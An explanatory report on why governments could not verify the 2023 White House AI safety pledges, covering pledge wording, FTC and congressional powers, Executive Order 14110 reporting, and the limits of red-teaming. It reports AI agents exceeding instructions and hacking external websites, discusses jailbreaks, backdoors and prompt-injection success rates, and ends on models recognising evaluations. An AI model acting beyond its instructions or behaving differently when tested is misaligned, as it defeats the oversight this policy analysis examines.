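# Why governments could not verify voluntary AI safety pledges

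## What did the companies promise, and what would it take to check?

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their new models for dangers, guard them against theft, and work toward sharing what they knew about risks with governments and each other. Nine more companies followed over the next year or so. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these pledges as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments. They concern generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound on request. No law required the pledges, and the White House assigned no agency to check whether the companies kept them.

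President Biden convened the first seven companies on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined last, on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

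Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the first seven companies included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build the strongest systems of the time. The September group was more mixed. Some of its members, as Wang and colleagues point out, largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect their models fits them badly.

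### The eight pledges

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, runs to a few pages. In short form, the companies undertook to:

1. test their models for misuse, societal risks and national security risks, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased models against hackers and disloyal insiders;
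4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar marks that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail, and what people should and should not use them for;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

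The first three bear most directly on dangerous models, and their exact wording matters.

Pledge 1 concerns red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously to find its weaknesses. External red-teaming is done by people outside the company. The companies promised "a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases, drawing on independent experts. They also promised to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools and control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination. The White House's September announcement described testing of AI systems "before their release", but those words are not in the numbered pledge, where the companies promised only a regime "for" public releases.

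Pledge 3 covers model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Fist described them for CNAS as a software file listing billions to trillions of numbers. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and can often remove its safeguards with some further training. The companies promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, and storage in an "appropriately secure environment". These promises apply only to weights a company wants to keep private, so Meta did not break the pledge by publishing the weights of Llama 2 in the same week as the July announcement. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the White House's language on such releases a gaping hole, and noted that an uncensored version of Llama 2 appeared online within a day.

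Pledge 2 is the loosest of the three. Its heading begins "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments", and the firmest act it requires is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing common standards. That forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, and companies will engage with governments "as appropriate". The pledge doesn't specify what information a company has to share or how soon. A company that joined a forum and disclosed very little there could reasonably argue that it had kept the pledge.

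### Which models, and for how long

In the July text, the White House added a clause limiting any pledge that mentions particular models to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause names the models that marked this frontier, the highest level of capability anyone had reached, among them OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, read this as a promise about only the next generation of models, which excluded every product already on the market.

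The clause for the September signatories, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Suppose Cohere, one of the September signatories, had finished a model later that autumn that beat everything it had built before but was weaker than GPT-4. The September text would have committed Cohere to red-teaming the model, publishing a report on it and protecting its weights, while the July text would not have committed it to any of these.

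The September wording is probably broader than the July wording for most companies, but read literally, it can also be narrower. The July text compares a new model with models that companies have released, while the September text compares it with the best model the signatory has produced. Suppose a company keeps a very strong model in-house and sells a weaker one that still outperforms everything else on the market. The company would have to red-team the weaker model under the July clause but not under the September clause.

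It is unclear which clause applies to which company. Wang and colleagues describe the September wording as a modification of the pledges' scope, but the September text contains no statement that the first seven companies had adopted it, and the copy on OpenAI's website has the July wording. The difference is large for Apple, whose models would count under the July clause only if they surpassed the whole industry, but under the September clause if they surpassed Apple's own earlier work. The White House announced that Apple had signed "the voluntary commitments" but did not specify a version.

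Both texts also lack a measure of "overall more powerful". A new model may be better at programming and worse at medicine than its predecessor, and in practice the company decided whether such a model was in scope. The clause matters for pledges 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The pledges on information sharing, societal research and large social problems have no such limit, but they are the vaguest.

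The September text is also softer in other places. The White House added "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" to the pledges on red-teaming and information sharing. It also added that companies need only attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Both qualifications are reasonable, since a music generator, for example, has little need for a nerve-agent test. But each one leaves the company another judgement to make, which an outsider would then have to assess.

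In both texts, the companies say they intend the pledges to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The pledges therefore have no expiry date. The clause does not specify whether the regulations have to be federal, or whether a law on watermarking alone, for example, would end only the fifth pledge or leave all eight standing. It also does not specify who would decide.

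The 2023 White House pledges formally outlasted the administration that collected them. In the autumn of 2023, Biden issued an executive order on AI that built on the pledges. The order was later rescinded, but according to Wang and colleagues, nobody undid the pledges. It is hard to tell how much the signatories still think about them. On its voluntary commitments page, updated in July 2026, Anthropic links its safety practices to later pledges, such as those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and the G7 code of conduct, but not to the 2023 ones. This is not evidence that Anthropic withdrew from them, and many of the practices it lists are ones the 2023 pledges call for.

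### What is missing from both texts

The July text lacks four things one would expect in an agreement meant to be checked, and the September revision did not add them.

The White House wrote in July that the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but no pledge has a date by which a company must have, for example, its insider threat programme running. The companies also do not have to report to any official on how they carried out the eight pledges. Pledge 6 commits them to a public report on each significant new model in scope, but the report must include dangerous capabilities only as far as it is "responsible to publicly disclose" them. The pledges do not name anyone to check compliance. The Associated Press, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), reported on the day of the announcement that some pledges called for third-party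 oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Nor do the pledges define compliance. Wang and colleagues found no "decidable criteria" in them for whether a company had done enough, and had to write thirty yes-or-no criteria of their own before they could score any company.

The independent experts in pledge 1 are meant to look for weaknesses in a model. They do not fill the third gap, because the pledge does not make them or anyone else responsible for checking whether the company brought in enough experts, gave them enough time, or acted on what they found.

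### Standard, access and competence

Routine health inspections of restaurants work because three things are already in place.

One is a standard for what counts as compliance. In the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Voluntary National Retail Food Regulatory Program Standards* (2024), each item on the agency's model inspection form corresponds to numbered clauses of the Food Code. Item 12, that food arrives at the proper temperature, refers to clause 3-202.11, which both the inspector and the cook can read.

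The inspector also needs access to the evidence. *Inspection*, an American Samoa health rule published by the American Samoa Bar Association, requires a food business, on request, to let inspectors enter all parts of its premises and copy its records of the food it bought. This is an audit right, a legal power to inspect a company's records, systems or staff without its consent. Access would be much weaker if the owner could choose the day of the visit and show inspectors only the dining room.

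Finally, checking a promise requires someone competent to judge what the evidence means. For example, under the Texas Administrative Code's *Competency of Inspectors and Access*, food business inspectors should be registered sanitarians, sanitarians in training, or people who have met the FDA's basic training standards.

The companies also promised to keep model weights in an "appropriately secure environment". What counts as appropriate depends on the threat, since storage that would stop a careless employee might not stop a foreign intelligence service. A checker would need access to at least the list of people who can open the files, the logs of who did, and some way of testing the defences. It would also need security engineers who know how AI companies store and run their models and who can reach a verdict independently of those companies. The pledges provided none of this. Within days,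 Fist wrote for CNAS that he wanted the pledges paired with ways for companies to prove they had satisfied them, because doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk, especially in security.

To check a pledge, a government needs capable engineers, access to the company, and a standard to judge it by. Without access, even excellent engineers can only read what the company publishes. If the government has access but no standard, it can collect a great deal of evidence without being able to tell whether the company passed.

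### Verification and enforcement

Verifying a promise means using evidence beyond the company's own word to establish whether the company kept it. A promise can be unverified without having been broken, since an AI company whose security nobody has examined may have excellent security. Most of the 2023 pledges are unverified in this sense.

Enforcement is separate from checking. It means imposing a consequence when a company is found to have broken its promise. In Texas, a temporary food stall that fails to correct its violations in time must stop serving once the authority issues a closing order. The order relies on an earlier inspection, but an inspector without the power to close a stall could still report accurately on the state of its kitchen.

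Critics of voluntary pledges tend to focus on the lack of penalties, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no terms on enforcement or compliance in the July announcement. The firm also saw one possible way a company could be penalized. Breaking a public promise may deceive consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission can pursue under its general powers. But the commission would first have to learn that a company had broken its promise, and the pledges gave it no way to find out.

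## What could the US government compel the companies to show?

The 2023 pledges gave the US government no right to inspect AI companies, but other laws gave it ways to demand information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business practices, could order companies to hand over documents. Congress could subpoena them. From late 2023, the Commerce Department could require reports on the largest models. Only the Commerce Department's power was aimed at the same subjects as the pledges, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

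### Questions the FTC could ask

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To investigate a possible violation, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers or sworn testimony.

Section 6(b) of the same act lets the FTC question companies without any particular violation in mind. According to the National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026), the FTC uses it for wide-ranging studies, in which companies must answer written questions about their business, conduct, practices and management. A recipient can petition the FTC to narrow or drop either kind of order. If a company ignores a 6(b) order, the FTC can sue, and the company risks penalties if it keeps refusing.

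The FTC can investigate a company without evidence that it broke a promise, though it would need such evidence to win a case. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. In the autumn of 2023, the FTC could probably have asked the first seven signatories which outside experts had tested their latest models and for how long, how many people could open the files holding the models' weights, and when their insider threat programmes had started.

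These powers would have produced limited evidence. A company writes its own answers to a 6(b) order. A demand for documents covers only existing records, and the company's lawyers work out which ones fit the request. A company that hadn't logged who opened the weights would have had no record of it to provide. Neither power lets FTC staff arrive unannounced or test security by trying to break into the servers. The FTC also has to keep trade secrets confidential, so it might have satisfied itself about a company's security without the public learning the result.

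The FTC did question AI companies in these years, mostly about matters other than the safety pledges. About a week before the July 2023 announcement, the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand over ChatGPT. A summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, says the agency's requests included OpenAI's public statements about the capabilities, accuracy, limitations and risks of its products, and any research on how consumers understood them. Some of that material may have overlapped with the pledges on testing and public reporting, but the FTC sent the demand before the pledges existed.

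In January 2024, six months after the first seven companies made their pledges, the FTC sent compulsory 6(b) orders to five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet). They had 45 days to respond, but the questions were about investments, partnerships and competition. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. This allowed it to get non-public information on how companies view children's safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The agency could evidently make AI companies provide safety information when it chose to.

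### Would a broken pledge count as deception?

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

Suppose an AI company signed the pledges and then let hundreds of employees copy its model weights, even though their jobs did not require it. The FTC would first need a specific claim, and the third pledge's limit on access would be one. An investigator could compare the list of people with access against their job descriptions.

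Most of the other wording is much harder to use. A company with one part-time employee watching for disloyal insiders could call its programme "robust", and the FTC would have to show that the word means something more. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the red-teaming pledge specifies no common series of tests or benchmarks. A company would have broken that pledge if it brought in no outside testers for a model in scope, but it could argue that two testers for a week were enough.

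In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because the order gave no usable test for what was reasonable. The case concerned an order rather than a company's promise, but a judge asked to rule on a promise of an "appropriately secure environment" would face much the same difficulty.

The claim would also have to be false or misleading. The company has a decent defence, because failing to keep a promise does not by itself make the promise a lie. It could say that it had meant to restrict access and had fallen behind. The FTC could answer that the companies undertook the commitments "immediately", and that a company which leaves them on its website for years is telling readers how it works now. The FTC has previously treated failures to keep public promises as possible violations of Section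 5, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted when the pledges came out.

In 2020, for example, the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while holding the keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled the case. Engineers could check the claim by examining Zoom's system because "end-to-end encryption" has a technical meaning. Very few phrases in the pledges have a technical meaning that would allow such a check.

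The two sides would probably fight hardest over materiality. The company would say that it made its promise to the White House in a policy debate, and that nobody chooses a chatbot because of who can open the weights file. A stolen model would not necessarily expose any customer's data either. The company might add that the First Amendment protects statements on public policy more strongly than advertising. The Supreme Court took up a related question in *Nike v. Kasky* (2003), about Nike's public defence of its factories, but dismissed the case without deciding it.

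The FTC's best reply is that trust affects which AI products customers buy. A hospital or bank choosing between two models may well prefer the developer that has publicly promised outside testing and strong security, and the FTC generally presumes that express claims are material. Its argument is stronger if the company repeated the promise in its marketing.

A case resting only on the text of the pledges looks weak. The company could dispute the meaning of most of the adjectives and argue that the model fell outside the scope clause. A case would be much stronger if the company had told customers that it currently restricts access to its weights, and its own records showed otherwise. But the FTC would then be enforcing the marketing claim, and the pledge would be background evidence.

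Section 5 also covers unfair practices, which need not involve any claim by the company. The FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. An unfairness case would avoid the argument over what a company promised, but it would establish whether the company had harmed people and only incidentally show whether it had kept its promises.

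### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported that the companies had recently disclosed cases in which their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond human instructions and hacked external websites. In ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official said the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the investigation had begun in the summer.

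The agency sent its first known demands for documents on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI each received more than 50 pages of demands. The requests covered security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. This combination is promising for a deception case because investigators can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with its internal records of how they performed.

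Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), an agency spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had announced no date for the testimony and no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

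*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also extends to METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse safety incidents. This could matter a good deal because an outside evaluator may hold notes, test results and correspondence that the AI company did not write and cannot select. If the FTC had questioned the outside testers of 2023 in the same way, it could have checked the companies' accounts of their red-teaming against a second set of records.

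Neither of Curi's reports mentions the 2023 pledges. The requests on safeguards may well produce evidence about testing and security, but mostly about the companies' practices in 2026. The FTC may also never publish what it receives. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted in early October that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

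A California case gives some idea of how slow compulsory questioning can be. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 over an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sued the company on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

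An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, official questioning revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had, though without the details Bonta wanted. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published its own technical report on the attack and an independent one.

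Securities law also compels companies to disclose information, although nobody designed it for checking AI safety. Companies that want to sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened protections against the theft of model weights. The disclosure shows investors that Anthropic thought its protections needed work, but not whether they were adequate before or after the delay.

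### Letters from Congress

Congress has broader investigative powers than the FTC. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject on which Congress could legislate, without showing that consumers were harmed. Companies normally can't refuse by claiming trade secrecy. If a company defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the matter for prosecution. But a subpoena needs approval from a committee or its chair. Individual members can only write letters, which a company may answer as it likes.

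Members of Congress asked about the pledges in letters. In July 2024, after press reports about safety practices at OpenAI, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the White House commitments an important step toward building trust and asked how the company was keeping its public promises on safety. Several of their questions closely matched the pledges, such as whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release and what the company did to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models.

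OpenAI replied in just over a week. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the company's safety procedures and restated several of its commitments. The senators could not obtain the test records or access logs behind the company's own account without a subpoena, and no committee is known to have issued one over the eight pledges.

In the widest congressional inquiry involving the signatories, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to all sixteen of them, and no other companies, in March 2025. He wanted their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. He did not ask whether they had tested their models or protected their weights.

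### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

President Biden came closest to giving the government evidence on the pledges when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and gather information about it. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", its term, broadly, for large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health.

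Companies had to report on three things: their training plans and how they protected the training process, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests. The first pledge covers red-team tests, and the third covers model weights. Companies that had promised to protect their weights now also had a legal duty to tell the government how they did it.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that had fast connections between its machines and a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in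 a little under twelve days.

This was a much clearer test than "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", because anyone with the right figures can do the sum. Training a model of the usual kind takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

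6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

or a little over a third of the threshold. One of the largest models of its time therefore did not trigger the duty on its own. A company with models of this size would have had to report because of a bigger model it was planning, or because of its computing cluster. Signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were not known to be training anything near this scale, probably had nothing to report.

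It is hard to say how much information the government received. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, especially on safety tests. Later that year the Commerce Department said that its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, had carried out a pilot survey. The department did not publish which companies answered or what they said, so officials may have held good evidence about some of the pledges without outsiders knowing.

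In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Companies would have to notify it every quarter if they were training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau estimated that the rule would affect no more than fifteen companies. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order, and with it the reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

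### Why a report is not an inspection

A compulsory report is better evidence than a blog post because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime. Officials can also insist on answers to questions that the company would rather not discuss in public.

But the company still writes the report. It could state, for example, that 60 employees have access to the weights of its best model. An inspector with the right to audit could pull the access list from the server, compare it with staff records, and find that 200 contractors can reach the same file through a shared account. The company might not have lied, since its security team may not have known about the account. An official who only reads the report could not discover the shared account.

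Biden's order told the government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had conducted in certain areas, such as biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had no result to report, and the order gave officials no power to run the test themselves.

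The Defense Production Act mentions inspecting books, records, premises and property as well as requiring reports, but Biden's order and the Commerce Department's proposed rule required only reports. This was as much a choice as a limit of the law. It is uncertain whether a president could have used the act to send inspectors into AI laboratories. Critics already thought Biden was stretching a national defence law by using it to collect reports, and a company facing inspectors would have had good reason to sue.

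### Who could have judged the evidence?

The White House knew in 2023 that it lacked expert staff as well as legal powers. On the day of the July announcement, its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the administration would press Congress for "capacity", "experts" and regulatory authority, according to WilmerHale.

The government did have some of the skills. Scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories could judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The intelligence agencies knew how foreign governments steal secrets from companies. In January 2023, NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks, and the FTC set up an office of technologists the next month. But when the companies made their pledges, no federal body had the job of testing frontier models, and few officials had ever examined one from the inside.

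The Commerce Department began to fill this gap in November 2023, when it announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute got its first director in February 2024, and in April it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, as its head of AI safety. By the end of 2024, its staff had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary access agreements. The staff could probably have understood a company's red-team results and noticed when an important test was missing.

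The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, had the legal power to require reports from the companies, but its main work was export control. The people best able to judge a model worked elsewhere in the department. They could not compel a company to show them anything, so they worked only with what the companies agreed to give them.

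## Why was the red-teaming pledge hard to check?

Even an official with subpoena power and good engineers would have struggled to decide whether a company had kept the first pledge. The companies promised a testing regime that gives "significant attention" to certain dangers, which one company might take to mean far less work than another would. In the same pledge, the White House correctly called this kind of testing "an open area of scientific inquiry", and with the science unsettled, it was hard to set a standard for passing.

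### What the wording leaves open

The pledge names five fairly specific dangers, from weapons to discrimination, so a checker could at least ask to see one test for each.

The red-teaming pledge leaves most details of the testing open. It calls for "independent domain experts" without defining independence, so a biologist might count even if the company pays her by the day and her contract bars her from publishing. The pledge sets no minimum length for the testing and doesn't specify whether testers should get the final model or an early version, with or without its filters.

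The red-teaming pledge also doesn't require a company to hold a model back, whatever the tests find. The White House's preamble refers to a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but none of the numbered pledges sets a safety threshold for release. A company could find that its model gives real help with a nerve agent, record the finding, and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge as written.

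Early red-teaming varied about as much as the pledge's wording allowed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on models including OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some companies handpicked experts, while others hired crowdworkers or used language models to attack other language models. In two cases, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

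All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. This is weak evidence that the companies released anything dangerous, since they also tried to fix what the testers found. But Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the fixes were sufficient, because companies had no standard way of reporting them. They also saw a conflict of interest in companies testing their own models, because internal testers may never recommend blocking a release. They added that outsiders who would recommend blocking a release often lack the power to do it.

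Six exercises found through public reports are a small sample, and companies may have done better work in private. But a government checker in 2023 had no accepted professional standard to apply, and later publications don't suggest that the method has settled since. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which Microsoft's red team published in 2025, acknowledges many open questions about how to run these exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on technical flaws in models and neglecting the wider systems around them.

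### The evidence a checker would need

To judge one model, a checker would want five records, roughly in the order in which a company would produce them:

1. The test plan, written before testing starts, with the dangers the company intends to examine and the results that would worry it. Without the plan, nobody can tell whether the company dropped a test that was going badly.
2. The exact version of the model, including its filters and standing instructions. A clean result for a version from March may not hold for the one the public gets in May.
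3. The testers' access and time, meaning who they were, what they could do with the model and for how long.
4. The raw results, with the prompts and the model's responses, so that someone else can score them again.
5. The release decision, including who made it, which results they had read and what they changed because of them.

Feffer and colleagues wrote a set of questions on similar topics. For example, companies would state before red-teaming what level of risk they consider acceptable, and afterwards name the person responsible for each fix. A checker could have turned these questions into a form.

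A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release, now supplies some of this evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, is more than 190 pages long. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the results come from the final snapshot of the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations itself and names the UK AI Security Institute among the outside testers. It also explains that it bases its conclusions about catastrophic risks on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend across earlier snapshots.

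The card is much weaker as a substitute for the test plan and the raw results. A company publishes the card after testing, so readers can't compare the tests it ran with the tests it had planned. Anthropic discloses that it may skip expensive work, such as trials measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not advance the frontier of capability. The policy is sensible, but readers have to trust the company's judgement about which models those are.

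Scores can also be wrong. OpenAI reports in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it corrected some health results 19 days after release because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. A reader with only the first version would have had little chance of spotting the error.

The 2023 pledge probably did not require Anthropic to red-team Opus 5. Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, so Opus 5 falls outside both versions of the scope clause. The card is therefore evidence of Anthropic's reporting habits in 2026 rather than of compliance with the pledge.

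### What outside testers can reach

Most outside testers of the leading models have had black-box access, meaning they type in requests and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this leaves large gaps. Testers can't try every possible request, or even come close, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).

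With white-box access, testers can examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. If a model refuses every question about a dangerous virus, a black-box tester sees only refusals, while a tester who can retrain the model may find that it still has the knowledge and that a small amount of training brings it out.

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. This matters more for checking the pledge than access to the model's internals. If a company released a model in June, a checker who questions the model in December cannot establish whether the company tested it for biological risks before release. The checker needs the company's records from before June.

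*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but points out that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. It also suggests that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Black-box tests can persuasively show that a problem exists, since a harmful answer is evidence however the tester obtained it, but they are much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

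Time limits also made the pledge harder to check. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, they write, testers usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. A European code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies can also rush their own staff, and press reports alleged that OpenAI did so with GPT-4o in 2024. But if outsiders get longer, the company may keep changing the model while they test it, then release a version they never tested.

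Companies sometimes offer assurances instead of documents. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful to METR, but a checker would still want to see the internal results.

### What 300 clean attempts prove

Say that testers make 300 independent attempts to get weapons advice from a model, drawing each one at random from the requests the model will face, and every attempt fails. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

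(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%.

If testers make *n* attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a failure, the true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million such requests. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

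Even this is too favorable to the company, because real red-teaming attempts are neither random nor independent. Testers who write 20 attacks and rephrase each of them 15 times have made 300 attempts. If all the rephrasings of an attack succeed or fail together, those 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 14%. Feffer and colleagues found similar clustering in practice. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce.

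Attackers adjust their requests after each refusal, and someone who finds a phrasing that works can post it online for thousands of others to copy. The failure rate in real use may therefore depend on one attack the testers never thought of.

In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI tries to account for persistent attackers by counting the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attacks. This standard is much harder to meet, because a model that fails 1% of the time on independent attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. In OpenAI's test of hidden instructions in outside material such as web pages, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, but that still leaves 2,100 successes per million attacks of the same kind. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

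A failure is much easier to interpret than a clean report, since a single harmful answer proves that a weakness exists. Because the pledge was to test, a company whose testers found nothing may have complied fully, but a checker can't conclude from its report that the model is safe.

### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use, which is doubtful for recent models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real need or measured the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

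They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

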